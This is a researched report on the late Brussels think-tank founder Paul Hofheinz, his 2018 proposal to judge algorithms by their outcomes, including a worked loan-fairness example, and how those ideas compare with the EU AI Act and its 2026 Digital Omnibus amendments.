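# Paul Hofheinz on AI regulation in Europe and the EU AI Act

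## Who Paul Hofheinz was and what the EU AI Act does

Paul Hofheinz was an American journalist who co-founded the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank for economic and digital policy, in 2003 and ran it as president until his death in April 2025. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others according to the harm they could do, and leaves most alone. Hofheinz wrote about how governments should treat algorithms before the EU proposed any such law. The dispute in Brussels over whether the Act places too heavy a burden on European AI companies is now serious enough that the EU postponed a large part of it in July 2026.

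### A reporter who started a think tank

Hofheinz lived and worked in Europe from 1985. *Paul Hofheinz*, a short CV from the European Forum Alpbach, lists a history degree from Yale and a master's in Russian politics from the London School of Economics. He wrote for Time in London and became an associate editor of Fortune, where he spent two years as Moscow bureau chief. His coverage of the Soviet collapse won him an Olive Branch Award from a New York University centre in 1992. From 2000 to 2003, he reported on EU economic affairs and financial-market regulation for the Wall Street Journal in Brussels. That job matters most for his later work because it let him watch closely how the EU makes rules for an industry.

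The think tank takes its name from the Lisbon Strategy, the EU's commitment to become the world's foremost knowledge-based economy. Colleagues at Public Digital, a consultancy that worked with Hofheinz, recalled in their tribute *Rest in peace, Paul* that he took the Commission (the EU's executive) at its word and kept challenging European politicians about the commitment. They credit Hofheinz and his wife Ann with founding the think tank. The Lisbon Council's *New Leadership, Same Values* (2025) also names the entrepreneur Tjark de Lange as a co-founder, alongside Ann Mettler.

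Marshall and Lewis (2025), in *PPI Statement on Passing of Paul Hofheinz*, described an American who wanted a united, prosperous Europe with closer ties to the United States. Their Washington think tank, the Progressive Policy Institute, had worked with him for 15 years. These are all tributes from friends and partners, so they are a better guide to his career than to his influence.

At his last public event, a summit on startups on 8 April 2025, he hosted John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He had cancer and died later that month. In May the board promoted David Osimo from director of research to executive director, and de Lange took over as president.

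### What the Lisbon Council does, and who pays for it

The Lisbon Council is a non-profit association under Belgian law. It publishes policy briefs and runs events, many by invitation only, where company executives meet Commission officials and members of the European Parliament. It also does much contract research, which gets less attention. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 22 No.1* (2025) counts more than 25 research consortia (groups of organisations that carry out a project together, here often with EU money) and more than 30 researchers. In one of these projects, a 20-member consortium simulated a large wildfire in Sardinia in June 2025 to test AI tools for emergency crews.

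Some of the briefs carry an author's name, and others are credited only to the think tank. This makes it hard to tell what Hofheinz himself thought, because a president doesn't write everything his organisation publishes.

The research explains most of the budget. The Lisbon Council's *Financial Report 2024* (2025), with audited accounts, gives income of €3.17 million for 2024, up from €2.31 million the year before:

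| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 | Share of 2024 income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | €1.81 million | €2.51 million | 79% |
| Donations | €0.31 million | €0.49 million | 15% |
| Research | €0.19 million | €0.18 million | 6% |

Nearly all of the 2023 grant money came from the EU. The Lisbon Council reported receiving €1,722,700 that year from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and €80,000 from two smaller EU programmes. It declared these amounts in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that deal with the EU institutions disclose their finances. LobbyFacts' *The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal asbl* reproduces the entry. The combined sum is within about €4,000 of the grants total in the accounts and makes up 78% of all income. The Lisbon Council has also said that EU-supported projects made possible roughly two-thirds of its activities in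 2021 and 2022.

For 2023 and 2024, the think tank also thanked companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stripe. The accounts give a single total for donations, with no amounts per donor.

The Lisbon Council took money from the Commission, which drafted the AI Act and helps to enforce it, and from several donors that develop AI models covered by it. In its register entry, the organisation says that it represents no outside interest, that it "does not allocate funds for lobbying", and that support from a funder implies no endorsement of its views. The entry lists artificial intelligence among the EU files the think tank follows, but none of the 20 high-level Commission meetings that LobbyFacts records from December 2014 to August 2023 has AI as its stated subject. Meetings with lower-level staff would not appear in those records.

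### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, so the same technique can have no duties attached in one product and be heavily regulated in another. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk.

The Act bans uses at the highest level, unacceptable risk. One example is social scoring, which means rating people in ways that unfairly threaten their rights. The second level is high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants. The third level covers AI that could mislead people about what they are dealing with. The main duty at this level is disclosure, so a chatbot has to tell users that it is a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no duties for it.

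The bottom level is by far the largest. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would stay unregulated, and it repeats that figure in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The estimate predates ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide.

A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose in one of eight sensitive areas listed in the Act, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy. In both cases, the maker does most of the work before the system goes on sale. The maker must assess and reduce the risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write detailed technical documentation, provide for human oversight, and reach a high level of accuracy and security. Afterwards, the maker must keep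 monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

Obligations under the EU AI Act depend on whether one is a provider or a deployer, roles defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The firm has most of the obligations, while the bank mainly has to supervise and monitor the tool in use. A bank that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service for its own use makes it a provider.

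The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the standard example. A model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a tool for sorting CVs, and an employer buys the tool. The first company is responsible for the model, the second is responsible for a high-risk system, and the employer is a deployer.

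The Commission's original draft had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* recounts that these were added during the negotiations, after generative AI had spread quickly. Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among these cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons.

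The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other systems. Fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover and are lighter for small firms, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*.

### From first proposal to postponement

According to Hoffmeister's history of the law, *The Dawn of Regulated AI* (2024), the Commission published its first thoughts on regulating AI in April 2018. Ethics guidelines from an expert group followed in 2019 and a White Paper in February 2020. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. According to RTR, an Austrian regulator, the Act appeared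 in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It entered into force on 1 August.

Companies' duties start in stages after the Act entered into force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has moved some of the start dates. The current dates below match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Digital Omnibus |
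|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | no change |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | no change |
| Disclosure duties, such as those for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | no change, except four extra months for marking the output of existing AI generators |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | not in the 2024 Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
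| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the lawmakers' reasons: technical standards, the detailed specifications that a provider can follow to show that it complies, were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the system. The regulation says this resulted in "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

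That statement is notable in an EU law about the EU's own law, and critics of the Act can fairly quote it. But it attributes the problem to the lateness of the standards and the supervisors. It does not describe the duties themselves as too heavy, and under the text the level of protection should stay where it was. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also finds the core obligations untouched. Apart from the new ban, the changes are fairly modest: simpler paperwork for somewhat larger firms, a softer duty to teach staff about AI, and more powers for the AI Office.

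A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union amendment that delays the duties also delays this cut-off, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its maker doesn't change the design significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

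Hofheinz died less than three months after the Act's first bans and its duty on staff training began to apply. The rules for general-purpose models followed that August, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties, the most important part of the Act for most companies it affects, have yet to apply.

Hofheinz published one substantial text on AI under his own name, a May 2018 brief on judging algorithms by their results, three years before the Commission proposed the Act. No known signed article or speech of his mentions the Act. The Lisbon Council's material on it was unsigned, published under other people's names, or came from guests at its events.

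## Hofheinz's 2018 argument for judging algorithms by their results

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a policy brief, Hofheinz argued that people set an algorithm's goals, so they can aim it at fair results and check regularly whether it produces them. Many people feared in May 2018 that algorithms trained on human records would copy human prejudice, but he thought this was nearly the opposite of the truth. According to the Lisbon Council's launch notice, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the brief followed 18 months of roundtables and expert presentations.

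### People choose the target

Hofheinz started from the optimisation target, the result that an algorithm's designers tell it to maximise. His main example was AlphaGo, the program with which the London lab DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He pointed out that the programmers told AlphaGo to "win" rather than to "play" Go. AlphaGo found its own way to win, including one move that Go masters at first took for a disaster, but people had decided what counted as success.

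Hofheinz then made a bolder claim, that most algorithms deliver results based on their target "more than on the data that exists within them". He gave two examples from Google. When a user asked Google's voice assistant whether it liked gay people, it gave a friendly answer that programmers had prepared so that it wouldn't repeat hateful comments from the internet. An image search for physicists returns mostly white men if nobody intervenes, but engineers can adjust it to give more prominence to Marie Curie and other women. Both cases show that people can override what the data would produce. They are weaker evidence that the target outweighs the data, because in both cases the data would have produced unwanted results without human intervention.

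Hofheinz concluded that a society can build its values into its algorithms and use them to reduce discrimination, provided people first agree on what those values are. His examples were fair decisions, inclusion and an end to discrimination. He knew that such agreement was a lot to ask and called the existing debate deeply polarised, so he wanted to move the discussion from how to regulate AI to which values it should serve. His think tank, the Lisbon Council, was less careful about this distinction and advertised the brief as an "action plan for future AI regulation" in its *Newsletter, Vol.15, No.1* (2018).

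He also offered four quite general principles. The first is that humans are still in charge of AI, and the second is that good and bad people will both use it. The third is that the answer to its dangers is a broad discussion about the kind of society people want, including a better legal definition of fairness. The fourth is that this discussion has already begun, though Hofheinz was unhappy with its results so far and worried that an open society might leave some people feeling insecure or left out.

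### The seven-point programme

The recommendations are more concrete:

1. Show leadership. Hofheinz welcomed the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018. He wanted civil society to work on solutions as well as point out problems.
2. Avoid populist mistakes. He called it "a fool's errand" to pry open the "black boxes" of algorithms, because many programmers don't know how their own systems reach a conclusion.
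3. Monitor and manage. Algorithms should get written check-ups on their results, "annually, quarterly, perhaps even in real time". He modelled these on company accounts, which can give early warning that a business is in trouble.
4. Accept responsibility. Liability should rest with the owners and operators of the machines, and never with the code. A bank that refuses someone a loan should explain the refusal fully, even if AI played a part in it.
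5. Optimise outcomes. The public, policymakers and firms should know which target an algorithm pursues. In a driverless car, for instance, a person sets how quickly the car reacts and to what, and lives can depend on that choice.
6. Develop new standards and codes of conduct. Hofheinz put most hope in IEEE P7000, a technical standard for ethical AI. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was drafting it with several hundred experts and stakeholders. He also pointed to human-rights guidelines from the Council of Europe, a United Nations summit on AI, and 23 research principles from the Future of Life Institute.
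7. Strengthen online identity. Social media platforms should not carry posts, and particularly political advertising, from people whose identity nobody has confirmed. Hofheinz blamed fake news on the people who write it, and expected AI-made videos to make the problem worse. He thought that eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification, already provided the tools.

This programme centres on outcome monitoring, which means judging an algorithm by regular statistics on its results rather than by inspecting how it works inside. Hofheinz compared algorithms to employees, who need managers, who report to boards. But he didn't say which statistics a firm should produce, who outside the firm would read them, or what should happen if they looked bad. The law settles most of these questions for company accounts, and auditors can look at the records behind the totals.

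Hofheinz did not oppose regulation in general. He called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that began to apply that same month, "visionary legislation". He approved of its rule giving people the right not to be subject to decisions based on automated profiling alone. If an algorithm correctly predicts in 80% of parole cases whether a prisoner will reoffend, he wrote, it is still wrong in two cases out of ten, and judges have to look for those cases.

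### The loan example

Hofheinz's test case was a bank that grants loans by credit score. The bank approves everyone above a cut-off, which it sets according to its goal. It might want as many correct decisions as possible, demographic parity (a fairness rule under which each group gets the same rate of approvals), or a mixture of the two. He cited a Google web page by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, and the research paper it accompanies, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). That paper proposes a different rule, equal opportunity, under which qualified people in each group have the same chance of approval.

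The two rules can lead to very different lending decisions. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan. One bank predicts repayment perfectly and lends to those 90 people. Another bank also makes 90 loans but gives 45 to each group, choosing the best applicants in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
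| Perfect prediction: loans granted | 60 | 30 |
| Perfect prediction: share of repayers approved | 100% | 100% |
| Equal split: loans granted | 45 | 45 |
| Equal split: repayers refused | 15 | 0 |
| Equal split: loans to people who default | 0 | 15 |
| Equal split: share of repayers approved | 75% | 100% |

The perfect bank satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. The second bank does the reverse, by refusing 15 people who would repay and lending to 15 who would default. Wattenberg and colleagues assume in their simulation that a good loan earns $300 and a default loses $700, so the perfect bank makes $27,000 and the second bank makes $12,000. The second bank could make $18,000 under the same parity rule by lending to only 30 people in each group. Compared with the perfect bank's lending, group A would then lose 30 good loans and group B would gain nothing.

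Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender would keep 69.8% of the maximum profit under demographic parity, 92.8% under equal opportunity and 99.3% under a single cut-off for everyone. But under the single cut-off, black applicants who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian ones.

Hofheinz mixed up these two rules. He described demographic parity correctly, but then described "equal opportunity" as a result where applicants in one group "receive as many loans as applicants in another group", which is roughly demographic parity again. He also called the true positive rate a "sweet spot" at which the algorithm has avoided many errors of both kinds. The rate measures only what share of the applicants who would repay get a loan, so a bank that approves every applicant has a true positive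 rate of 100%, however many of them default.

In a footnote, Hofheinz credited Hardt and colleagues with showing that a formula designed for both loan success and gender balance can get a better result than one that prioritises either. But their case study was about race, and every fairness rule they tested reduced the lender's profit.

The main argument still holds despite these slips, since a bank still has to choose a target. They are a bigger problem for a programme that relies on statistics, because a regulator who followed Hofheinz's wording would flag the perfect bank and pass the one that turned away 15 good customers.

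His claim that profiling can remedy discrimination as well as cause it was better supported. To satisfy equal opportunity, a lender often has to know which group an applicant belongs to and set a different cut-off for each group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* makes the general point that purposely unequal treatment can produce equal outcomes. But two people with the same score may then get different answers, which many would also call discrimination.

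### Objections to outcome monitoring

Biased or patchy data can spoil a system even when its designers have chosen a sensible target. Luukas Ilves, a colleague of Hofheinz's and the Lisbon Council's deputy director, gave an example in *Responsible, Safe and Secure AI* (2018). An algorithm was supposed to recognise tanks, but the training photos with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so it learned to tell the weather instead. The same thing can happen less visibly in lending, where income and neighbourhood may carry information about race, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes.

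Hofheinz's best reply is that monitoring would catch such failures. A few photos of tanks in sunshine would have exposed the problem, and Ilves himself wrote that this kind of bias is visible only in aggregate results. I think the reply works when the records used for checking are sound, but Hardt and colleagues warn that they may not be. For example, if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, arrest records will make a biased parole algorithm look accurate. A bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid it, so it can't tell from its own records whether it satisfies equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues used credit-bureau data, which include people's debts to other lenders, and a regulator would need something similar.

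Even with good data, fairness rules can conflict. One rule requires a risk score to mean the same thing in every group, so that if 70% of white applicants with a certain score repay, 70% of black applicants with that score do too. Another requires equal error rates across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups repay at different rates, no score can satisfy both rules unless it predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) restates this result.

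This conflict was central to a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, rejected comparisons of error rates among people who did or did not reoffend. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts that the company instead wanted to compare how often its high-risk and low-risk labels proved wrong in each group.

Hofheinz could answer that this is why he wanted a debate about values. Mathematics can't settle which rule a parole board should use, so people have to. Agreement may also be easier within a single field. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a systematic comparison for credit scoring that recommended equal error rates because wrongly granting a loan and wrongly refusing one have different costs. But his condition is harder to meet than he suggested. Everyone in the COMPAS dispute could sincerely favour "fairness"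 and "non-discrimination" and still disagree about the program. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, likewise says that people who share an abstract idea of fairness may still disagree about how to put it into practice.

The most direct challenge to outcome monitoring comes from the paper Hofheinz cited for his loan example. Hardt and colleagues imagined two lenders. One scores applicants partly by their group, or by a stand-in for it such as the languages they speak at home. The other uses only wealth, which directly predicts repayment but differs between the groups. The authors chose the numbers so that the scores, group memberships and repayments have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases. Any test that uses only those figures must give both lenders the same result, although most people would judge them differently. Hardt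 and colleagues concluded that passing such a test is not "proof of fairness", nor does failing it prove unfairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves a broader result, that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair.

Hardt and colleagues' findings also offer a decent defence of Hofheinz's argument. They found that looking inside an algorithm doesn't help much by itself, because even someone who sees all the inputs can't tell the two lenders apart without knowing what the inputs mean and what causes what. They recommend using the statistics to find "potential concerns that require further scrutiny", which is close to Hofheinz's idea of an early warning. But that scrutiny means asking what the algorithm uses and why, so a ban on looking inside would stop the investigation right after the warning.

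Hofheinz didn't quite follow such a ban himself, because he wanted banks to explain refusals fully. It is hard to see how a bank could do this if nobody knows how its system reached the answer. One possible solution is in a footnote, where he read the GDPR as giving people either a detailed explanation of a decision or a general description of its basis, and added that its practical meaning remained to be seen. A bank could tell an applicant that her score was 590 and the cut-off 620 without knowing how the system calculated the score. To explain the score, it would need a simpler model or one of the explanation techniques that Ilves described as promising. Ilves counted explainability among the possible safeguards, but warned that such measures are costly and that lawmakers should consider carefully when to require them.

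### What changed after 2016, and Google's part in it

Hofheinz had written about AI at some length once before, as lead author of *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2016), a discussion paper that the Lisbon Council published jointly with Google and FTI Consulting. The paper argued that AI would raise productivity, needed plenty of data, and could benefit Europe if built into high-end manufactured goods. Hofheinz warned against "scare mongering" and asked regulators to let the market develop rather than try to block "problems" that might not exist. He saw their main task as making sure everyone could share the benefits.

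The 2016 paper doesn't discuss discrimination, the main subject in 2018. Hofheinz was also more critical of data protection in 2016, when he called European data policy "sometimes overly restrictive" and complained that national governments were adding their own requirements to the GDPR. His later praise for the law is only partly a reversal, since much of that complaint was about the national additions. He first suggested dealing with fake news by bringing back some form of human editor, but two years later he wanted to identify the people who post it.

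Hofheinz continued to believe that people must make the important judgments. In 2016 he said that "machines can't think; they can only calculate". In 2018 he wrote of machines that "think autonomously", but he still doubted that a computer could explain why a dropped fork falls to the floor. Today's language models can do that easily, so this part of his argument is now weak, though his view of liability doesn't depend on it.

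Hofheinz's work on AI continued to involve people at Google. Greg Corrado, a senior scientist there, opened the roundtable for the 2016 paper, according to the Lisbon Council's *Newsletter, Vol.13, No.2* (2016). In the 2018 brief, Hofheinz thanked Corrado and seven others for "opening the doors of the Zurich-based Google lab so widely" and for letting him ask "so many stupid questions". One of the seven, Fernanda Viégas, co-wrote the web page on which he based his loan example. He also thanked Commission officials and took sole responsibility for any errors.

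Google had an obvious interest in rules that would leave its algorithms closed, and Hofheinz learned much of what he knew about machine learning from its staff. That is a reason to check his technical claims, some of which were wrong, but it isn't evidence that Google dictated his conclusions. The identity checks he proposed would have been a considerable burden for Google, which owns YouTube.

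## How his proposals compare with the Act's rules

No known article or speech by Hofheinz compares his 2018 proposals with the AI Act, so the comparison below is this report's own. It follows his test case, a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Suppose a software firm (the provider) sells a scoring system to a bank (the deployer) in 2028, after the duties for such systems have begun. The European Commission publishes the current text of the Act online, one article per page, including the Digital Omnibus changes.

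### What the software firm does before the sale

The firm has to check its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and prevent or correct them. Under Article 11, it also has to write technical documentation that shows the authorities how the system meets the requirements. Annex IV requires this documentation to include the system's general logic, main design choices and optimisation target. Hofheinz similarly wrote that policymakers should know what an algorithm is optimised for. But he wanted the public to know too, and the firm doesn't have to publish the documentation.

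Most of the other work the Act requires before a sale has no counterpart in his proposals. Hofheinz proposed regular checks on results, but no test that a system must pass before anyone uses it. He did accept that, from the start, programmers had to set the target and an algorithm needed "a good set of data", as he put it in the Lisbon Council brief. The Act therefore mostly adds to his proposals on this point and contradicts little in them.

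Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor for these early checks, according to the preamble to the European Union's Digital Omnibus. So the firm assesses its own scoring system and declares that it complies.

It makes sense to do some of this work early, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank's repayment records leave out everyone it refused. If everyone relied on results alone, a faulty system could turn away good customers for a long time before anyone noticed. But no firm can test in advance for everything that might go wrong, such as a recession that makes old repayment data misleading.

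The firm can follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, authorities then presume that the system meets the requirements those standards cover. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes a forthcoming standard that should turn the legal duty of human oversight into engineering methods.

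This is close to Hofheinz's sixth recommendation, except that he favoured the IEEE's project. Engineers, companies and governments from around the world could take part in it, and he called it "the only format where common views could make a substantial difference". An IEEE standard carries the legal presumption only if a European body adopts it.

### What happens when the bank uses it

The bank must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Before first use, it must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The Digital Omnibus lets it reuse parts of any data protection assessment it has already done under the GDPR.

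Human oversight is one of the closer matches between Hofheinz's proposals and the Act. Hofheinz wanted judges to look for the two parole cases in ten that an algorithm gets wrong. Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, reverse their output and stop them. It doesn't require a person to review every loan decision. Hofheinz read the GDPR as setting a stricter standard, with a person "in the loop" for decisions about individuals.

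Both versions rely on people noticing the machine's mistakes. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis cite experiments in which users trusted a machine's suggestions too much even when they knew it was biased. The Act addresses this tendency, called automation bias, only by requiring that the system help overseers "remain aware" of it. A loan officer could be fully aware of the tendency and still accept every recommendation the system makes.

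Hofheinz's programme centres on monitoring outcomes, and the European Commission's *Article 72* contains a similar rule. The software firm must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The bank may provide some of these data. A bank that builds its own system can include this monitoring in the internal controls that financial law already requires.

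The article doesn't set a timetable, whereas Hofheinz suggested yearly, quarterly or even real-time reports. The Act also doesn't specify a fairness rule, so a firm can't tell from the text whether to aim for demographic parity or equal opportunity. Hofheinz left the same question open, and it is probably the most important one for a refused applicant.

The Digital Omnibus loosened the monitoring rules. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for monitoring plans, but it now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The European Union says this gives firms more flexibility. The change also takes the Act further from Hofheinz's model of company accounts, which investors can compare because companies prepare them under common rules.

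The Act is consistent with Hofheinz's view that nobody should be able to blame the code. All of its duties fall on companies, public bodies and other people or organisations, and most breaches can cost them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But Hofheinz placed liability on "the owners and operators of the machines", which in his example means the bank, while the Act places most duties on the firm that built the system. The Act also has no rule on who should compensate a wrongly refused applicant, so it covers only part of what he meant by liability.

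### What a refused applicant can ask for

The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. If a refused applicant asks for an explanation, the bank must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. This right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, if that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

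Hofheinz had asked for this right in 2018. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the Commission left it out of its first proposal. On this point, Hofheinz's brief was therefore closer to the final law than the Commission's proposal was.

Hofheinz wanted a "full explanation", but Article 86 may require less. A bank might tell a loan applicant only her score, the cut-off and that the loan officer followed the result. That would describe the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but not why she got that score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must learn enough to challenge a decision effectively. The applicant could hardly do that without knowing what lowered her score. BEUC's reading fits the purpose of the right better, but banks could argue that the wording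 requires less.

The right under Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR covers some automated decisions. High-risk systems already on the market in December 2027 are also exempt from nearly the whole Act unless their design has changed significantly, so an applicant refused by a 2026 system may have no claim under Article 86.

She can also complain to the authority that enforces the Act. For a bank, this is normally the national financial supervisor.

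### Whether the Act opens the black box

Hofheinz's reason for leaving black boxes closed, that many programmers can't explain their own systems' conclusions, has much less force against a duty to disclose how a firm built and tested a system, which the firm does know. The Act mostly requires this kind of disclosure:

| What the firm or bank provides | Who gets it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities | Target, design choices, data and tests |
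| Instructions for use | The bank | Accuracy, limits and how to read the output |
| Training and test data | Authorities that need them for their work | What the system learned from |
| Source code | Authorities, as a last resort | How programmers wrote the software |
| Explanation of a decision | The applicant | The system's role and the decision's main elements |

Access to source code seems the closest to opening the box, but Article 74 of the Act restricts it tightly. An authority must give reasons for its request, must need the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and must have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. Even then, it can learn little from a neural network's code about why the system refused a particular person, because the decision depends on numbers learned in training.

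The Act gives authorities easier access to the training data, which goes beyond anything Hofheinz proposed. Hardt and colleagues' example of two imaginary lenders whose results looked identical shows why this access is useful.

Article 13 comes closest to what he warned against. It requires a system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. A strict reading could rule out a system whose scores nobody can explain. But a bank can interpret a score without tracing every calculation if it knows what the score predicts, how often it is wrong, and for which groups. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help a firm comply. So the Act gives firms a reason to build systems they can explain, without banning every system they can't explain completely.

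Hofheinz's answer to black boxes was to hold the bank responsible and watch its results. That could reveal a pattern of unfair refusals, but it wouldn't tell an applicant whether her own refusal was a mistake. Ruschemeier and Bareis would probably want more. They treat black boxes as a problem of power, because people can't understand how a system reached a decision about them.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

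Hofheinz's method for fighting discrimination needs data on who belongs to which group. But the GDPR forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so it is easier to check whether a bank treats women fairly.

An exception in Article 10 of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk.

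The conditions are still strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the sensitive data, limit their reuse, keep them from other parties and record why it needs them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The extension matters in the loan example because the software firm has the training data but the bank has the applicants. Under the old wording, a bank that bought its system couldn't use the exception to test its own decisions, but now it can. The bank still can't pass the sensitive data to the software firm, which has to monitor the system, but it could presumably pass on overall error rates for each group. The exception already applies, 16 months before the high-risk duties begin, so that firms can look for bias in advance.

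Still, Article 4a only permits the bank to run such a test, and explicitly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias. Hofheinz wanted "statistical monitoring of all of our algorithms", which would need such tests, but the Act leaves them optional for banks.

The exception may not cover his whole method either. Equal opportunity can require separate cut-offs for different groups, and to apply them the bank would need to know each applicant's group for every decision. But the bank must delete the data after correcting the bias, which fits a temporary check better than permanent use. A separate cut-off for each ethnic group could also be illegal under EU anti-discrimination law, which still applies. It would be safer for the bank to use the data to find the problem, then have the firm retrain the system or remove a misleading input, so that all applicants face the same rule.

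### Fake videos

Hofheinz wanted platforms to confirm the identity of people who post, partly because he expected convincing AI-made videos. Article 50 of the Act relies on labels instead and does not require anyone to prove who they are. The European Commission explains that since August 2026, companies that launch AI generators have had to add marks that software can detect, and deployers have had to tell people when they are seeing a deepfake.

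The labelling duty has a gap where Hofheinz saw the main danger. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so someone who posts a fake video out of spite doesn't have to label it. The mark added by the AI tool may still show that the video is AI-generated, but only if the tool follows the Act and nobody removes the mark.

An identity check would make it easier to find the person who posted a fake video. But it wouldn't tell viewers that the video is fake, and a politician whose identity had been verified could still post one. It would also take away the anonymity that whistleblowers and dissidents depend on, a drawback Hofheinz didn't discuss.

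Hofheinz blamed whoever made the fake, but the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps also applies to the company that made the tool. A company may no longer sell a generator that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this use.

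## Competitiveness and the cost of the Act

A common complaint about the AI Act is that testing data, writing documentation and monitoring systems cost European companies too much. In his last months, Hofheinz hosted both critics of EU regulation and officials who apply the Act. There is no known signed statement by him on the Act, but this doesn't show that his views had changed since 2018.

### The Lisbon Council's events in 2024 and 2025

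In an unsigned text from the summer of 2024, the Lisbon Council announced a project to help more European start-ups grow into large companies. It promised to focus on how governments could help firms expand across borders, "not on the rules and regulations that need to be repealed".

Later that year, Hofheinz chaired a panel at the AI for Science Forum in London, which the Royal Society and Google DeepMind hosted. The panel discussed the infrastructure and rules that could help AI produce scientific breakthroughs. The Lisbon Council's *Newsletter Vol. 21 No.2* (2024) lists his panellists, including Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, but quotes nothing Hofheinz said.

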